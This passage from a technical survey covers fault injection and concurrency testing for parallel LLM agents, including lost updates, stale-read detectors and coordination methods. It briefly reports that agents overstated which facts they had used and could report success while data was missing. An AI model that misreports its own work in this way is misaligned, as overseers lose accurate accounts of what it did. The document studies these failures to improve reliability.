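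The first copy runs the agents in the other one-at-a-time order, B before A. In the second, B reads before A's change and writes after it. Both copies contain the same delayed write, so B's choice of code at that point can't explain a difference between them. The controller should hold the write equally long in both, in case the delay itself causes trouble, such as a broken connection.

If A never looks for code that depends on cents, the first copy will also fail, which points to careless editing rather than a concurrency failure. B may also run its own tests after the write, notice the error and repair it. The experiment should record these repaired runs separately from runs that end with the error still present.

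If the test failed in 10% of the first copies and 50% of the second, 25 pairs would usually be enough to detect the difference. The controller waits for particular actions instead of a fixed time, so the intended order occurs in every pair, however long the models take to write.

The 50% would apply only to runs in which that order occurs. Estimating how often it occurs when nobody controls the agents' timing requires records of what agents read and wrote in ordinary parallel runs.

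## Chaos engineering and injected faults

Delaying agent B's write in the shop experiment changed only the order of events. Every tool call still worked, and both agents finished their tasks. In practice, agents also crash, replies go missing, and locks outlast the agents that took them. Some collisions happen only after such a fault. Engineers look for these collisions through fault injection, deliberately causing a crash, delay or lost message to see how a system responds. Chaos engineering uses fault injection in controlled experiments.

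### How Netflix tests its service

Much of the method comes from Netflix, whose video service depends on many programs running on many machines. A tool called Chaos Monkey picks virtual machines in the live service at random and shuts them down, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. A larger monthly exercise simulates the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe the procedure behind such exercises:

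1. Choose a measurable output that shows the system is working normally.
2. Predict that it will stay normal in both a control group and an experimental group.
3. Inject a realistic fault into the experimental group.
4. Look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the prediction.

Netflix's main measure is the number of users who start a video each second. It follows a regular daily pattern, so engineers can easily spot an unusual drop. Processor load doesn't show whether people can watch anything, so engineers don't use it as the main measure. They still monitor internal measures like this and may end an experiment early if one looks wrong.

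Basiri and colleagues illustrate the steps with a service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers select a small percentage of users, split them into two groups and make every request to this service fail for one group. If the interface falls back to playing videos from the beginning, both groups should start videos at about the same rate.

Running an experiment on only a few users also limits the damage. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short online statement of the method, makes the engineer responsible for containing it. A literature review also titled *Chaos Engineering* (2024) adds rollback, a prepared way of returning the system to its normal state.

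One failure that Basiri and colleagues saw at Netflix involved shared state. A service briefly returned an error, and a cache stored the error as if it were a valid answer. Other programs that made the same request then received the stored error, even after the service had recovered.

### The same steps for agents

For agents that share a codebase, the normal condition could be that every accepted edit is present at the end, all tests pass and no locks remain. Tests alone aren't enough, since an agent can delete another agent's work that no test covers. Agents also sometimes fail when no fault is injected, so the prediction has to be that the condition holds as often with the fault as without it.

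Netflix can compare large groups of users at the same moment, but a tester of agents may manage only a few dozen runs, so the runs in each pair must be as similar as possible. Agents are easier to isolate, though. Basiri and colleagues prefer to experiment on the live service because no test system fully reproduces it, but anyone can copy a repository into a disposable container. On a live cluster, however, testers would have to limit the fault to a few unimportant objects, and rollback wouldn't undo what other agents had done in the meantime.

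The faults below are mostly manageable for an agent working alone. They become more dangerous when other agents are using the same state.

| Fault | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| An agent crashes while renaming a function in several files | It restarts and finishes the job | Another agent may mistake the half-finished rename for a bug and reverse it |
| A notice that prices are now in dollars arrives late | Nobody else needs the notice | Another agent writes its shipping rule in cents |
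| An agent crashes without releasing a lock | It restarts and removes the lock | The others may wait indefinitely |
| A write succeeds but the reply never arrives, so the agent repeats it | The file stays the same | The repeated write may erase another agent's change |

Parallel work can itself cause such interruptions, as it did when Anthropic's 100 agents overloaded the machine they shared.

Locks that expire after a set time prevent endless waiting, but they can let two agents edit at once. Suppose a lock lasts five minutes and agent A pauses for six. Agent B takes the lock and starts editing, then A resumes and writes as if it still held the lock. A test of expiring locks therefore needs pauses longer than the expiry time as well as crashes.

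### One experiment in full

Suppose the shop keeps its shipping rates in one file, and the agents' editing tool always replaces the whole file. The file starts with a rate for the United States. Agent A has to add a rate for Canada, and agent B has to add one for Mexico.

| Step | Event | Rates in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A writes the file, but the reply doesn't arrive | US, Canada |
| 2 | B reads the file, adds its rate and writes it | US, Canada, Mexico |
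| 3 | A receives a timeout error and repeats its write | US, Canada |

If the agents took turns, in either order, the file would contain all three rates, even if A repeated its write. Losing Mexico's rate is therefore a concurrency failure in the strict sense. A could avoid it by rereading the file before retrying the write, and the experiment measures how often A does so.

1. Start A. When it writes the file, let the write take effect but hold back the reply.
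2. Run B to completion.
3. Save the files and A's history, and make two copies. In the control copy, tell A that the write succeeded. In the fault copy, tell A that the call timed out.
4. Let A finish in both copies, then check the file and run the tests. Repeat all the steps until there are 30 pairs.

In the normal condition, all three rates are present and correct and the tests pass. Both copies contain the same first write by A, the same work by B and the same delay, so only the reply differs. A further set of runs should let B finish before A starts and then give A the same timeout. If A damages the file in those runs too, the way it retries causes the damage even without overlap.

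The main measure is how many pairs have only one copy that meets the normal condition. If six pairs fail only after the timeout and none fail only in the control copy, an exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03. If the timeout caused a loss in a quarter of runs and the control runs never failed, 30 pairs would produce a significant result about 80% of the time. No losses in 30 runs would still be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 10%. The tester should also record whether A reread the file and whether it reported success while Mexico was missing.

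The experiment also needs stopping rules. A run ends and counts as a failure if it reaches 20 minutes or if A sends the same write five times. The whole experiment stops if an agent reaches anything outside its container, or if more than three of the first ten control runs fail, because the controls would then not represent normal operation. Otherwise the tester completes all 30 pairs, because checking after each pair and stopping at the first significant result would make a false alarm more likely.

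The same setup can test a fix, such as an editing tool that rejects writes to a file that has changed since the agent last read it. This tool should block A's second write.

### Writes that succeed without a reply

Xu (2026) studied nearly the same fault in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, but without a second agent. A write is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Xu's system passed actions from 96 recorded model responses to a database, while the test program caused crashes, lost replies and other faults. The recordings kept the actions identical across versions of the system.

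In 200 trials with a crash after a write or a repeated request, three simple versions each carried out an action more than once in 117. The full version gave each action a fixed identifier, which the database checked, and never repeated one. In a later set of trials with lost replies, the simple versions' results depended on the kind of write:

| Action | Trials | Trials with a repeated write |
|---|---|---|
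| Add an alert | 16 | 16 |
| Create or update a ticket | 17 | 17 |
| Change a case's status if it is still in the expected state | 17 | 0 |

The last action was safe because the first write changed the status, so the second write no longer met the condition. The same kind of condition could protect another agent's change if it covers everything the write might overwrite.

Preventing repeated writes isn't enough to determine whether an agent's first attempt worked. Xu switched off the database check that follows a fault and kept the other protections. No action ran twice, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the write, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. The full version resolved these cases but completed only about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version.

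The test program sent the repeated requests and no model decided whether to retry, so the figure of 117 in 200 doesn't estimate how often live agents repeat their writes. Xu also cautions that the experiment doesn't establish how the system behaves under arbitrary concurrency. Updating a ticket twice may leave the same final value when nobody else touches it, but if another agent edits the ticket between the two updates, the second update can erase that edit.

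### Tool calls that fail

An agent can handle a timeout much more easily if the write never happened. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents that scheduled meetings, booked travel, handled support tickets and placed orders, in 1,280 runs. In one experiment, the test program disrupted roughly 15–20% of tool calls. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the faults were timeouts and 93.75% when they were rate limits, which are errors returned when an agent has made too many requests.

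Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts well and rate limits worst. But each figure comes from only 80 runs, and the difference between 79 successes and 75 could easily be chance. The simulated timeouts were also easy to handle because, according to the published procedure, the program returns the error without running the tool, so a retry can't repeat a completed write. The faults included outdated data, but each run had only one agent, so no other agent's work had made the data outdated.

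Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a fault injector between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them. The injector returned errors, altered results, delayed calls or left them unanswered. They compared 450 runs with faults with 450 in which the injector was present but changed nothing. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its normal score as one with 20 billion.

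The control runs make this a sound chaos experiment, but again only one agent worked on each task. When the injector simulated an unanswered call, it also blocked the call from reaching the tool. The experiment therefore couldn't produce the sequence in the shipping-rates example, where a write succeeds unnoticed and another agent builds on it.

### Messages that arrive late or incomplete

The most relevant evidence on late notices comes from *When Messages Go Wrong*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They dropped, delayed, shortened, corrupted or replaced messages between agents doing web, office and coding tasks. The faults reached their targets in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

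Some of these runs would have failed anyway, so comparisons with matching fault-free runs are more informative. In two arrangements where the worker's findings had only one route to the final decision, faults caused about 97% of otherwise successful runs to fail. In a third arrangement, which also sent the findings directly to the deciding agent, the failure rate was between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

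Incomplete messages were especially hard to notice. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76.2% of those where part of a message was missing. A notice that an agent has changed `price`, with no mention of dollars, might likewise be more misleading than no notice. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this with agents that edit the same state. In each of their setups, only one worker acted on the environment while the other agents planned, checked or decided, so a late message couldn't cause two agents to overwrite each other.

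In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems by altering prompts, agents' outputs and the routing of messages. Their robustness score is the percentage of tasks a system still solves with a fault, out of those it solves without one. MetaGPT, a group of agents that write software, scored above 93% when messages were repeated, looped or sent to the wrong agents, because its messaging code filters messages and discards duplicates.

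Each task ran only once without a fault, so this score can include ordinary variation between runs as well as the effect of faults. The problem could be large for the Camel system, which solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 before any fault was injected. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of the loss was due to chance. MetaGPT's agents share a pool of messages, but they work in sequence and don't compete to change it.

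Repeated control runs would also help to interpret results from llmmas-otel, a toolkit that records agents' actions and injects delays, errors and lost messages. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) used it to delay a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system whose agents design, write and test programs through conversation. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 6.6 seconds. Delaying a model's response by one second added 48 seconds on average, with a median of 13.9.

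Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the extra time to the delay spreading through later steps. However, an agent reads the same text whether or not it arrives a second late. Ordinary variation in how much the models wrote may account for much of the difference, and the paper doesn't report how much undisturbed runs varied. When several agents write at once, a one-second delay could have a more direct effect by changing which agent writes last. The toolkit could inject that delay, but the researchers leave coordination faults to future work.

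### Faults that are hard to find in a run record

In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out what went wrong after a fault. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 275 run records from five multi-agent systems, with 25 records for each of ten fault types and 25 without a fault. They removed all labels and asked a model to name the fault and the affected part of the system.

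DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of the five models tested, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty records, compared with about 9% for random guessing. Its top three guesses included the right fault in 24 of the 25 cases where a tool had returned an error, but in only one of the 25 where the fault had let a forbidden request pass a safety check, because the record showed an ordinary approval. Stronger models may do better.

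A lost update is likely to resemble the forged approval more than the tool error, since each agent's record shows a successful write. AgentChaosBench doesn't test this because none of its ten faults targets writes to shared state, though one of its systems drafts the chapters of a book simultaneously.

*PatchBoard* (2026) does target shared state, injecting 200 instances of each fault type, including malformed and unauthorized updates, to see whether they would contaminate it. A malformed or unauthorized update is wrong regardless of what other agents are doing, whereas A's repeated write of the shipping rates is well formed and authorized, and does damage only because B has written in between.

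*S-Bus* (2026) tests competing writes without injecting a fault. Four agents wrote to the same stored item, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. Overwrites were almost inevitable because the last write always replaced the earlier ones. None of these studies injects a fault into a write while another agent is trying to change the same data, so their failure rates don't measure how much more dangerous a fault becomes when agents share state.

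### Are the faults realistic?

Testers can inject only the faults they think of, so an agent system could pass every test of crashes and lost replies and then fail from a fault nobody included. Incident records can reduce this problem. Basiri and colleagues recommend looking at the causes of past outages, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* suggests prioritizing events that are frequent or would do the most harm.

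Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and proposed changes from 1,774 public tool projects, then injected faults in proportion to how often each type of failure appeared. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 discussions. Of the injected faults, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call until someone fixed the cause, and only 0.75% were transient.

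Those proportions are based on what people report, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. This bias matters particularly for race conditions, which may disappear when someone tries to reproduce them. Their categories also describe faults in a tool's reply, such as an error or a delay, but a lost update can occur even when every reply is correct.

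Logs of parallel runs are a better source for faults in shared state. In the runs that Li and colleagues labelled, subagents that stopped too early were about five times as common as retries that repeated earlier work. This suggests testing interrupted work first, although some early stops weren't crashes and some retries didn't repeat a write. The labels also don't show how often either problem occurs in ordinary use.

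A fault-injection experiment supplies only part of the overall rate of lost updates. Suppose replies go missing after one in 1,000 successful writes, and another agent changes the same file before the retry in 5% of those cases. If the experiment shows that the retry then erases the other agent's change 30% of the time, the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 15 lost updates per million writes. A thousand agents making 100 writes each per day would lose one or two updates a day. The 5% would have to be measured in runs where replies went missing without fault injection, because an overloaded machine that loses a reply may also delay the retry, giving other agents more time to write.

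## Finding anomalies in the record of reads and writes

Measuring how often another agent's write falls between a lost reply and the retry requires recording what agents read and write in ordinary parallel runs. Database testers already have programs that find violations in such records automatically.

### How Jepsen tests a database from outside

Jepsen is a project that tests whether databases and similar systems live up to the claims in their documentation. According to Jepsen's design overview, a test has five parts:

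1. A control program sets up the database on several machines and starts a number of clients, each of which does one thing at a time.
2. A generator gives the clients operations to perform, such as reading or changing a record.
3. A process called the nemesis injects faults while the clients work.
4. The control program records the start and end of every operation in a history.
5. A checker searches the history for errors.

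Some errors are easy to define. Jepsen's developer explains in *Everything Tagged "Jepsen"* that when testing a message queue, messages that went in but never came out may mean that data was lost, and messages that nobody sent may mean that data was corrupted. Transactions are harder to check because each result can look plausible on its own. One approach is to search for a serial order that explains all the results. Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020) say in *Elle* that an earlier checker of this kind became impractical beyond about a hundred transactions.

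### A write skew worked by hand

Elle, which Jepsen now uses to check transactions, builds a precedence graph and looks for cycles. Finding a cycle is fast, but inferring the graph's edges is difficult because clients don't see the order in which the database applied their writes. If one client sets a value to 1 and another sets it to 2, neither knows which write replaced the other.

Kingsbury and Alvaro solve this by having each write add a unique number to the end of a list. If a later read returns [3, 1, 2], the checker can identify which client made each change and in what order.

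For example, in the Django write skew, one agent deletes an attribute while another adds a reference to it. Suppose a test keeps the deletions in one list and the references in another, and both lists start empty.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A reads the references | [] |
| 2 | Agent B reads the deletions | [] |
| 3 | A adds deletion 1 | |
| 4 | B adds reference 2 | |

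Afterwards, a client reads both lists and gets [1] for the deletions and [2] for the references, so both writes took effect. The checker can now draw two arrows:

- A saw the references just before B changed them, so A must come before B.
- B saw the deletions just before A changed them, so B must come before A.

The arrows form a cycle, and trying both serial orders confirms the violation. If A had gone first, B would have read [1] in step 2, and if B had gone first, A would have read [2] in step 1. The checker doesn't need the times of the operations, and it identifies the anomaly from the kinds of arrow in the cycle.

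Kingsbury and Alvaro proved that, if every write is traceable in this way, a cycle that Elle reports must have occurred in every account of the database's behaviour that fits the history, except those that contain something worse, such as a transaction that read data from another that was undone. But Elle can miss violations, because a client that loses its connection may not know whether its transaction took effect, and the history contains no evidence of a write's effect if nobody reads it afterwards.

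Elle also doesn't cover searches by condition, which agents use constantly. It would miss the canary failure, where agent A listed the faulty deployments before agent B added another. To catch this, a tester would have to treat the list of deployments as an object that B changed, as the example above treats the references as a list.

### Which facts did the agent use?

Agents rewrite files and sometimes restore old versions, rather than adding unique numbers to lists, so the contents alone may not identify a write. A tester who controls the file store can identify each write by numbering every version. It is much harder to establish what an agent relied on. If an agent opens a file with 40 settings, the record shows that the model received all 40 but not which ones affected its code. The agent may also rely on a file it read an hour earlier, or on something it learned in training and never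 looked up.

*S-Bus*, a system that Khan described in May 2026, reconstructs an agent's read set from its network requests, so agents don't have to declare what they read. Agents fetch named items from a server, which records the version of each item it sends to each agent. When an agent submits a change to one item, the server rejects the change if any other item the agent fetched has since changed.

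*S-Bus* defines a structural race condition by the pattern of reads and writes alone. It occurs when two agents read the same item at the same version, both generate changes, and both commit them as changes to that version without rereading the item after the first commit. The paper also uses the term more broadly. In its main example, one agent switches a shared database description from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others write a migration and tests for PostgreSQL. This example doesn't fit the definition because the three agents write to different items, but the server would still reject the outdated work.

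In 8,400 steps by agents running GPT-4o-mini, only 26.1% of the items that an agent fetched or mentioned in a step came from a fetch in that step, and the rest came from earlier conversation. Looking back over the whole session helps, as in another experiment where the server's log contained 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

Agents overstated which items they had used. A language model and a person each judged 400 pairs of a step and an item. The model judged that 32% of the uses agents claimed weren't genuine, and the person judged that 49% weren't. The two agreed on 96.8% of the 93 cases that both considered clear, so most of the gap must come from unclear cases.

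*S-Bus* concludes that its log covers less than 70% of genuine uses, but this doesn't follow. If only 0.2% of the claimed items are missing from the log, and at least half of the claims are genuine, then at most 0.4% of the genuine ones are missing. The overstatement shows that the log contains many items that agents didn't use. The true coverage could still be lower if agents failed to mention items they used, but the 32% and 49% figures don't measure that.

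A log can also show a read of an item's latest version when the agent's work relies on an older one. In one experiment, added software detected when an agent mentioned an item and fetched the latest version for the log, but didn't make the model write its answer again. The final state was wrong in all 20 trials, the same result as with no protection.

### Khan's verified detectors

In June Khan published detectors for the four anomalies specific to agents. Each entry in the log covers one operation, with the values the agent read, the values it wrote and the time of each. To find a stale generation, the detector looks for an operation *i* that read an item and an operation *j* by a different agent that wrote the same item, where

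```
read time of i  <  write time of j  <  write time of i
value that i read  ≠  value that j wrote
```

Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that the detector reports a stale generation if and only if the log contains one. The detectors for phantom tools and reordered effects have the same guarantee. The detector for causal cascades flags any value that no logged write produced, including values that existed before logging began.

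These proofs concern the log, so they can't reveal a read that the software failed to record. Khan's model also assumes one shared store, that all of an operation's writes take effect at once, and that agents don't submit false records. It treats an AI model's response as fully determined by its input. The claim that an agent would have acted differently with the newer value depends on that last assumption, but the proofs don't. Khan separately proved that certain control software prevents stale generation. Those proofs also rely on correctly working locks and on two assumptions about how the software represents names and empty values.

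Khan then ran the detectors on 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three workloads.

| Workload | How the agents worked | Sessions with a stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and execute | The executor started after the planner had written its plan | 1% |
| Triage | Three agents handled a ticket, and their reads and writes could overlap | 35% |
| Edit and review | Both agents read a document before either wrote to it | 100% |

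Khan designed the plan-and-execute and edit-and-review workloads to produce extreme rates. Only the triage rate depended much on what the models did, and a second set of 100 sessions gave a similar rate, 33%. The results show that the detector responds to how work is arranged, but they don't estimate how often stale generations occur in ordinary use.

The detector found no stale generations in 600 records from the collection behind Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. This supports the view that the taxonomy mostly describes other kinds of failure. But Khan's software had to infer the shared items from the names and arguments of tool calls, and it couldn't convert the other 642 records.

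An ordinary transcript can also show events in the wrong order. Khan gave models a job with five steps, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. When a model requested several steps at once, LangGraph ran them simultaneously. In 24 of 33 such turns the steps took effect out of order, and in some runs live traffic started before the database existed. The transcript listed the results in the intended order all 33 times. The tools were simulated, with artificial delays, so these figures don't show how often this happens with real tools.

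### Lost updates in published software

Khan also reproduced a bug that users had reported in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, whose to-do list appeared during a run but disappeared at the end. By default, LangGraph keeps only the last value written, so an empty value returned by a later step replaced the whole list. In Khan's reproduction, two to-do items vanished under this default rule but survived under deer-flow's own rule for merging updates. Khan proved, for a model of LangGraph's behaviour, that a rule which adds each update to the existing ones never loses any. The repair in deer-flow then caused a new error, because another component had declared the same list with an incompatible type.

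Khan calls this a silent lost update, but it isn't strictly a concurrency failure. The step that erased the list came later in the workflow, so the list would have disappeared even if nothing had run in parallel.

In Khan's test of Letta, software that gives agents long-term memory, four agents each tried to add a line to the same block of text at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, the number expected if only the last write in each round survived. If the agents had taken turns, all 24 would have been kept.

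### Collisions before the pull request

Agents can also collide over who does a task, and these collisions may leave no trace in the finished code. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes grite, a task tracker that stores its records inside a Git repository. Each log entry records the agent, the task, the time and the action. It also shows whether the action replaced another agent's value or repeated finished work, and whether a lock request succeeded.

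From these entries, a program counts three kinds of problem:

- **Conflicting edits:** one agent replaces a value that another agent set.
- **Redundant rediscovery:** an agent completes a task that is already complete.
- **Lock starvation:** an agent's requests for locks fail several times in a row.

| Problem | No coordination | Locks only | Locks and a shared list of finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
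| Conflicting edits | 104 | 192 | 12 |
| Redundant rediscovery | 36 | 180 | 0 |
| Lock starvation | 0 | 128 | 12 |

Pull-request history would hide much of this. Besides abandoned work, it leaves out agents that never get a lock, because they make no commit.

The counts come from scripted agents working on abstract tasks, so they show what the log can reveal but not how language models behave. They also depend heavily on the setup. In a separate experiment with 32 agents, locks reduced conflicting edits from 410 to 138 instead of increasing them. Sarkar warns against comparing the absolute counts from the two experiments but doesn't explain why the effect reversed. The log also doesn't record what an agent read, so a conflicting edit may be a lost update or a deliberate correction by an agent that had seen the earlier value.

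### False alarms and missed conflicts

A structural race can be harmless. In one *S-Bus* experiment, four agents designed different parts of a data pipeline. With checking switched off, 590 of 639 commits (92%) came from agents that had read something another agent had since changed. *S-Bus* didn't measure whether the resulting designs were worse. In a coding experiment with a similar division of work, a model judged all 600 results coherent, 300 produced with checking and 300 without. That suggests most of the races were harmless, but a judge that approves every result may be too lenient.

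Preventing races can make the result worse. When four agents wrote to a single item, *S-Bus* rejected outdated changes and made the agents try again, so more of their contributions survived. But those contributions conflicted, so the final text contradicted itself in all 90 runs, compared with 77 of 90 without checking.

Khan estimated how often a stale value changed an agent's decision by giving agents the same prompt again with the newer value. In the edit-and-review workload, the decision changed in only 43 of 143 flagged cases. Repeating the prompt with the old value as well would show how many of those changes were due to chance.

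False alarms have several causes:

- An agent opens a file but doesn't use the part that changed.
- A value changes and then changes back. If the traveller in Khan's example had moved the trip from 14 to 21 June and back again before the agent booked the flight, the detector would still report a stale generation, although the booking would be right.
- New wording means almost the same as the old. In a flagged case from another of Khan's experiments, one agent had read an instruction to plan and carry out the organization of a file store, and another agent had then reworded it as an instruction to continue.

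A checker can also miss real conflicts. In the shop example, if agent A never looked for code that uses the prices, the precedence graph has only one arrow, from B to A, and so no cycle. Khan's detector would flag B's outdated read if B wrote its rule after A's change. Kimi Code's subagents disagreed about whether file permissions were numbers or text. The combined tests found that mismatch, but neither method would have found it if the subagents never opened each other's files.

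An evaluation therefore needs both the log and the tests.

| | Combined tests pass | Combined tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Cycle in the log** | The race was harmless, an agent repaired the damage, or the tests missed it | Concurrency may be the cause, and replaying the run in a different order can check this |
| **No cycle in the log** | Neither method found a problem | The cause may be an ordinary mistake, a poor division of work, or a read that the log missed |

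### The minimum log

An evaluation of parallel agents should record at least the following.

| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Model versions, settings, each agent's instructions and the initial files | Whether someone can repeat the run |
| Reads | The agent, the object, its version and the exact text returned, plus the query and result of every search, even an empty one | Whether the agent had outdated information |
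| Writes | The agent, the version it replaced, the new contents and whether the write took effect | Whose work disappeared |
| Order | A sequence number from the shared store for each read and write, and the start and end of each tool call | Which interleaving occurred |
| Model activity | Every response, every message between agents with its delivery time, and any text that the software removed from the context or summarized | Whether the agent knew about a change |
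| Locks and faults | Requests, refusals and expired locks, plus timeouts, retries and crashes | Whether an agent was waiting or repeating a write |
| Results | Each patch, with test results for the patch alone and for the combination | Whether the collision did any harm |

The sequence numbers matter because clocks on different machines can disagree. The version numbers would settle the question about Codex's overwritten file that Li and colleagues' hand-labelled records left open.

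A single shell command can run a script that reads and changes dozens of files, while the agent's log records only the command and its output. Comparing the files before and after the command reveals most of the writes, but not the reads. To capture the reads, the evaluation has to use the operating system's tracing, which can list every file a program opens. The tracing should also cover temporary directories, since two of Claude Code's subagents collided in one.

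Evaluators can also ask agents which facts they relied on, but should store the answers separately from the recorded reads, because agents may claim to have used facts they didn't.

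## What tests of coordination methods reveal about the failures

A log can show that an agent acted on outdated information, but not whether the run would have succeeded with current information. Testing a remedy can show that. If a failure disappears when researchers add one missing thing, such as a lock, a notice or an order of work, and change nothing else, the lack of that thing was probably part of the cause.

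It is hard to prevent agents' edits from colliding without changing anything else. When an agent is refused a lock, it also learns that someone else is using the file. Making agents take turns ends the overlap, but it also lets the second agent start from the first one's finished code. A remedy may also improve agents' work in general, for instance by giving them more time. A good test therefore includes tasks that don't collide, where a remedy that only prevents collisions should make no difference.

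*Claim Plane* includes such a check, because 15 of its 30 feature pairs are labelled conflicting and the other 15 clean. The table shows how many runs passed in each group.

| | Agents in parallel | One agent after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs | 3 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Clean pairs | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |

The difference between taking turns and working in parallel presumably came from the version of the code that the second agent started with. Taking turns didn't make the agents program better, since the clean pairs did no better with it. The software also sent requests to the model one at a time in both arrangements, so even the "parallel" agents never worked at the same moment. The size of the effect is uncertain because all 30 pairs come from seven CooperBench tasks.

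### Locks, retries, divided files and automatic merging

Locking, in the strict form that databases use, has three rules:

1. An agent takes a shared lock on an object before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it. Several agents can share a lock for reading, but an exclusive lock keeps everyone else out.
2. The agent keeps all its locks until it finishes.
3. If two agents are waiting for each other, the software undoes the work of one and restarts it.

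Optimistic checking lets everyone start without waiting:

1. The software records what each agent reads and holds its writes in a private copy.
2. When the agent finishes, the software checks whether anything it read has changed.
3. If nothing has, the writes take effect. Otherwise the software discards them and the agent starts again.

Locking and retrying both suit transactions that last milliseconds. An agent that spends 20 minutes on a task may keep others waiting for 20 minutes, and because it reads so widely, it locks far more than it needs. As tasks get longer, the work required by retrying grows even faster than the wait caused by locking. Suppose other agents' changes to data the agent has read arrive at random, once every ten minutes on average. A two-minute task then needs an average of 1.2 attempts, but a 20-minute task needs 7.4, or about two and a half hours of work.

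If the files are divided among the agents, none of them has to wait for a lock, but somebody has to predict the edits and order the tasks that depend on each other before the work begins.

Automatic merging uses conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, which some shared document editors also use. Each agent edits its own copy, and the software labels every insertion and deletion and exchanges these edits between copies. The rules for combining the edits guarantee that all copies end up identical, whatever order the edits arrive in.

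Copies of a file can match and still be wrong. Suppose the counter that started at 100 is text in a shared file, and one agent replaces it with 105 while the other replaces it with 150. Both insertions survive, so the file may contain 105150. A CRDT designed for counters would record "add 5" and "add 50" and arrive at 155, but most program code has no such rule for combining two changes.

### Ten pairs of tasks built to collide

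Lyu and colleagues tested several of these methods on ten pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair came from AIOpsLab or from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and the researchers wrote the second to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times per method, using DeepSeek v4 Flash. A run passed if its result matched what the two tasks would produce if run one after the other, in either order.

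| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Deadlocks or aborts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 | about 1 | 0 |
| Locking | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 |
| Optimistic checking with retry | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0 |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs passed. Locking and retry raised the pass rate sharply but eliminated nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent, the researchers' own system, came within 5% of the correctness achieved by running the agents one at a time.

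One of the ten pairs is the case in which the canary ended up on a bad image. Running its two agents in turn took 50.2 seconds. With locks, the agents deadlocked. Agent A had locked the list of deployments by reading it, so agent B couldn't add the canary, and B had locked geo by reading it, so A couldn't repair it. The software restarted B, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With retry, A's repairs invalidated B's survey of the whole cluster, so B discarded about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds. With CoAgent, which notified B that the image had changed, B corrected that one setting and the run took 32.8 seconds.

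All the methods used the same tools, so tools don't explain the differences between their results. Tools alone can help. In a separate experiment on 71 cluster problems with no competing task, an agent using CoAgent's growing tool library solved 63, while one with an ordinary command line solved 45. Because the methods shared the same tools, their results are good evidence that the order of reads and writes caused the failures. Locking, retry and CoAgent work very differently, but each is designed to keep the result equivalent to a serial order, and each produced most of the improvement on the same tasks.

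Coordination may cost less when agents collide less often or the software recovers differently. Khan found that a form of optimistic checking used about 8% more tokens on one workload. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no coordination with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Khan's software drops a conflicting operation instead of redoing it, so these figures exclude much of what made retrying expensive for Lyu and colleagues.

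### How CoAgent notifies and repairs

CoAgent doesn't block agents or make them start over. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software gives each one a rank. The final result must match a run in that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes, and prepares a way to undo each write.
3. When an agent reads something, the software hides changes by agents ranked after it.
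4. Writes take effect immediately. If a write by an earlier-ranked agent arrives late, the software undoes later-ranked writes where necessary and puts them in the right order.
5. If an earlier-ranked agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later one gets a notice. It decides whether its plan depends on the change and repairs only the affected part.

Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and emails, wait until all earlier-ranked agents have finished.

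The ranking prevents endless repairs. In the earlier example, x and y both start at 8, and two agents each set one of them to half of the other. If each agent got a notice of the other's change, both would keep halving their numbers forever. If agent A changes x and ranks first, only agent B gets a notice. A leaves x at 4, B changes y to 2, and the result is the same as if A had run before B.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable under three assumptions. First, the tasks must be well posed, and each agent must succeed at its task when working alone. Second, every action must go through a tool that declares its effects correctly, and agents must deal with notices before acting again. Third, an agent that gets a notice must judge correctly what to repair.

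The second assumption rules out an ordinary command line, so CoAgent has a separate agent that writes new tools on request. The third assumption failed in 5 of the 100 runs, when an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered.

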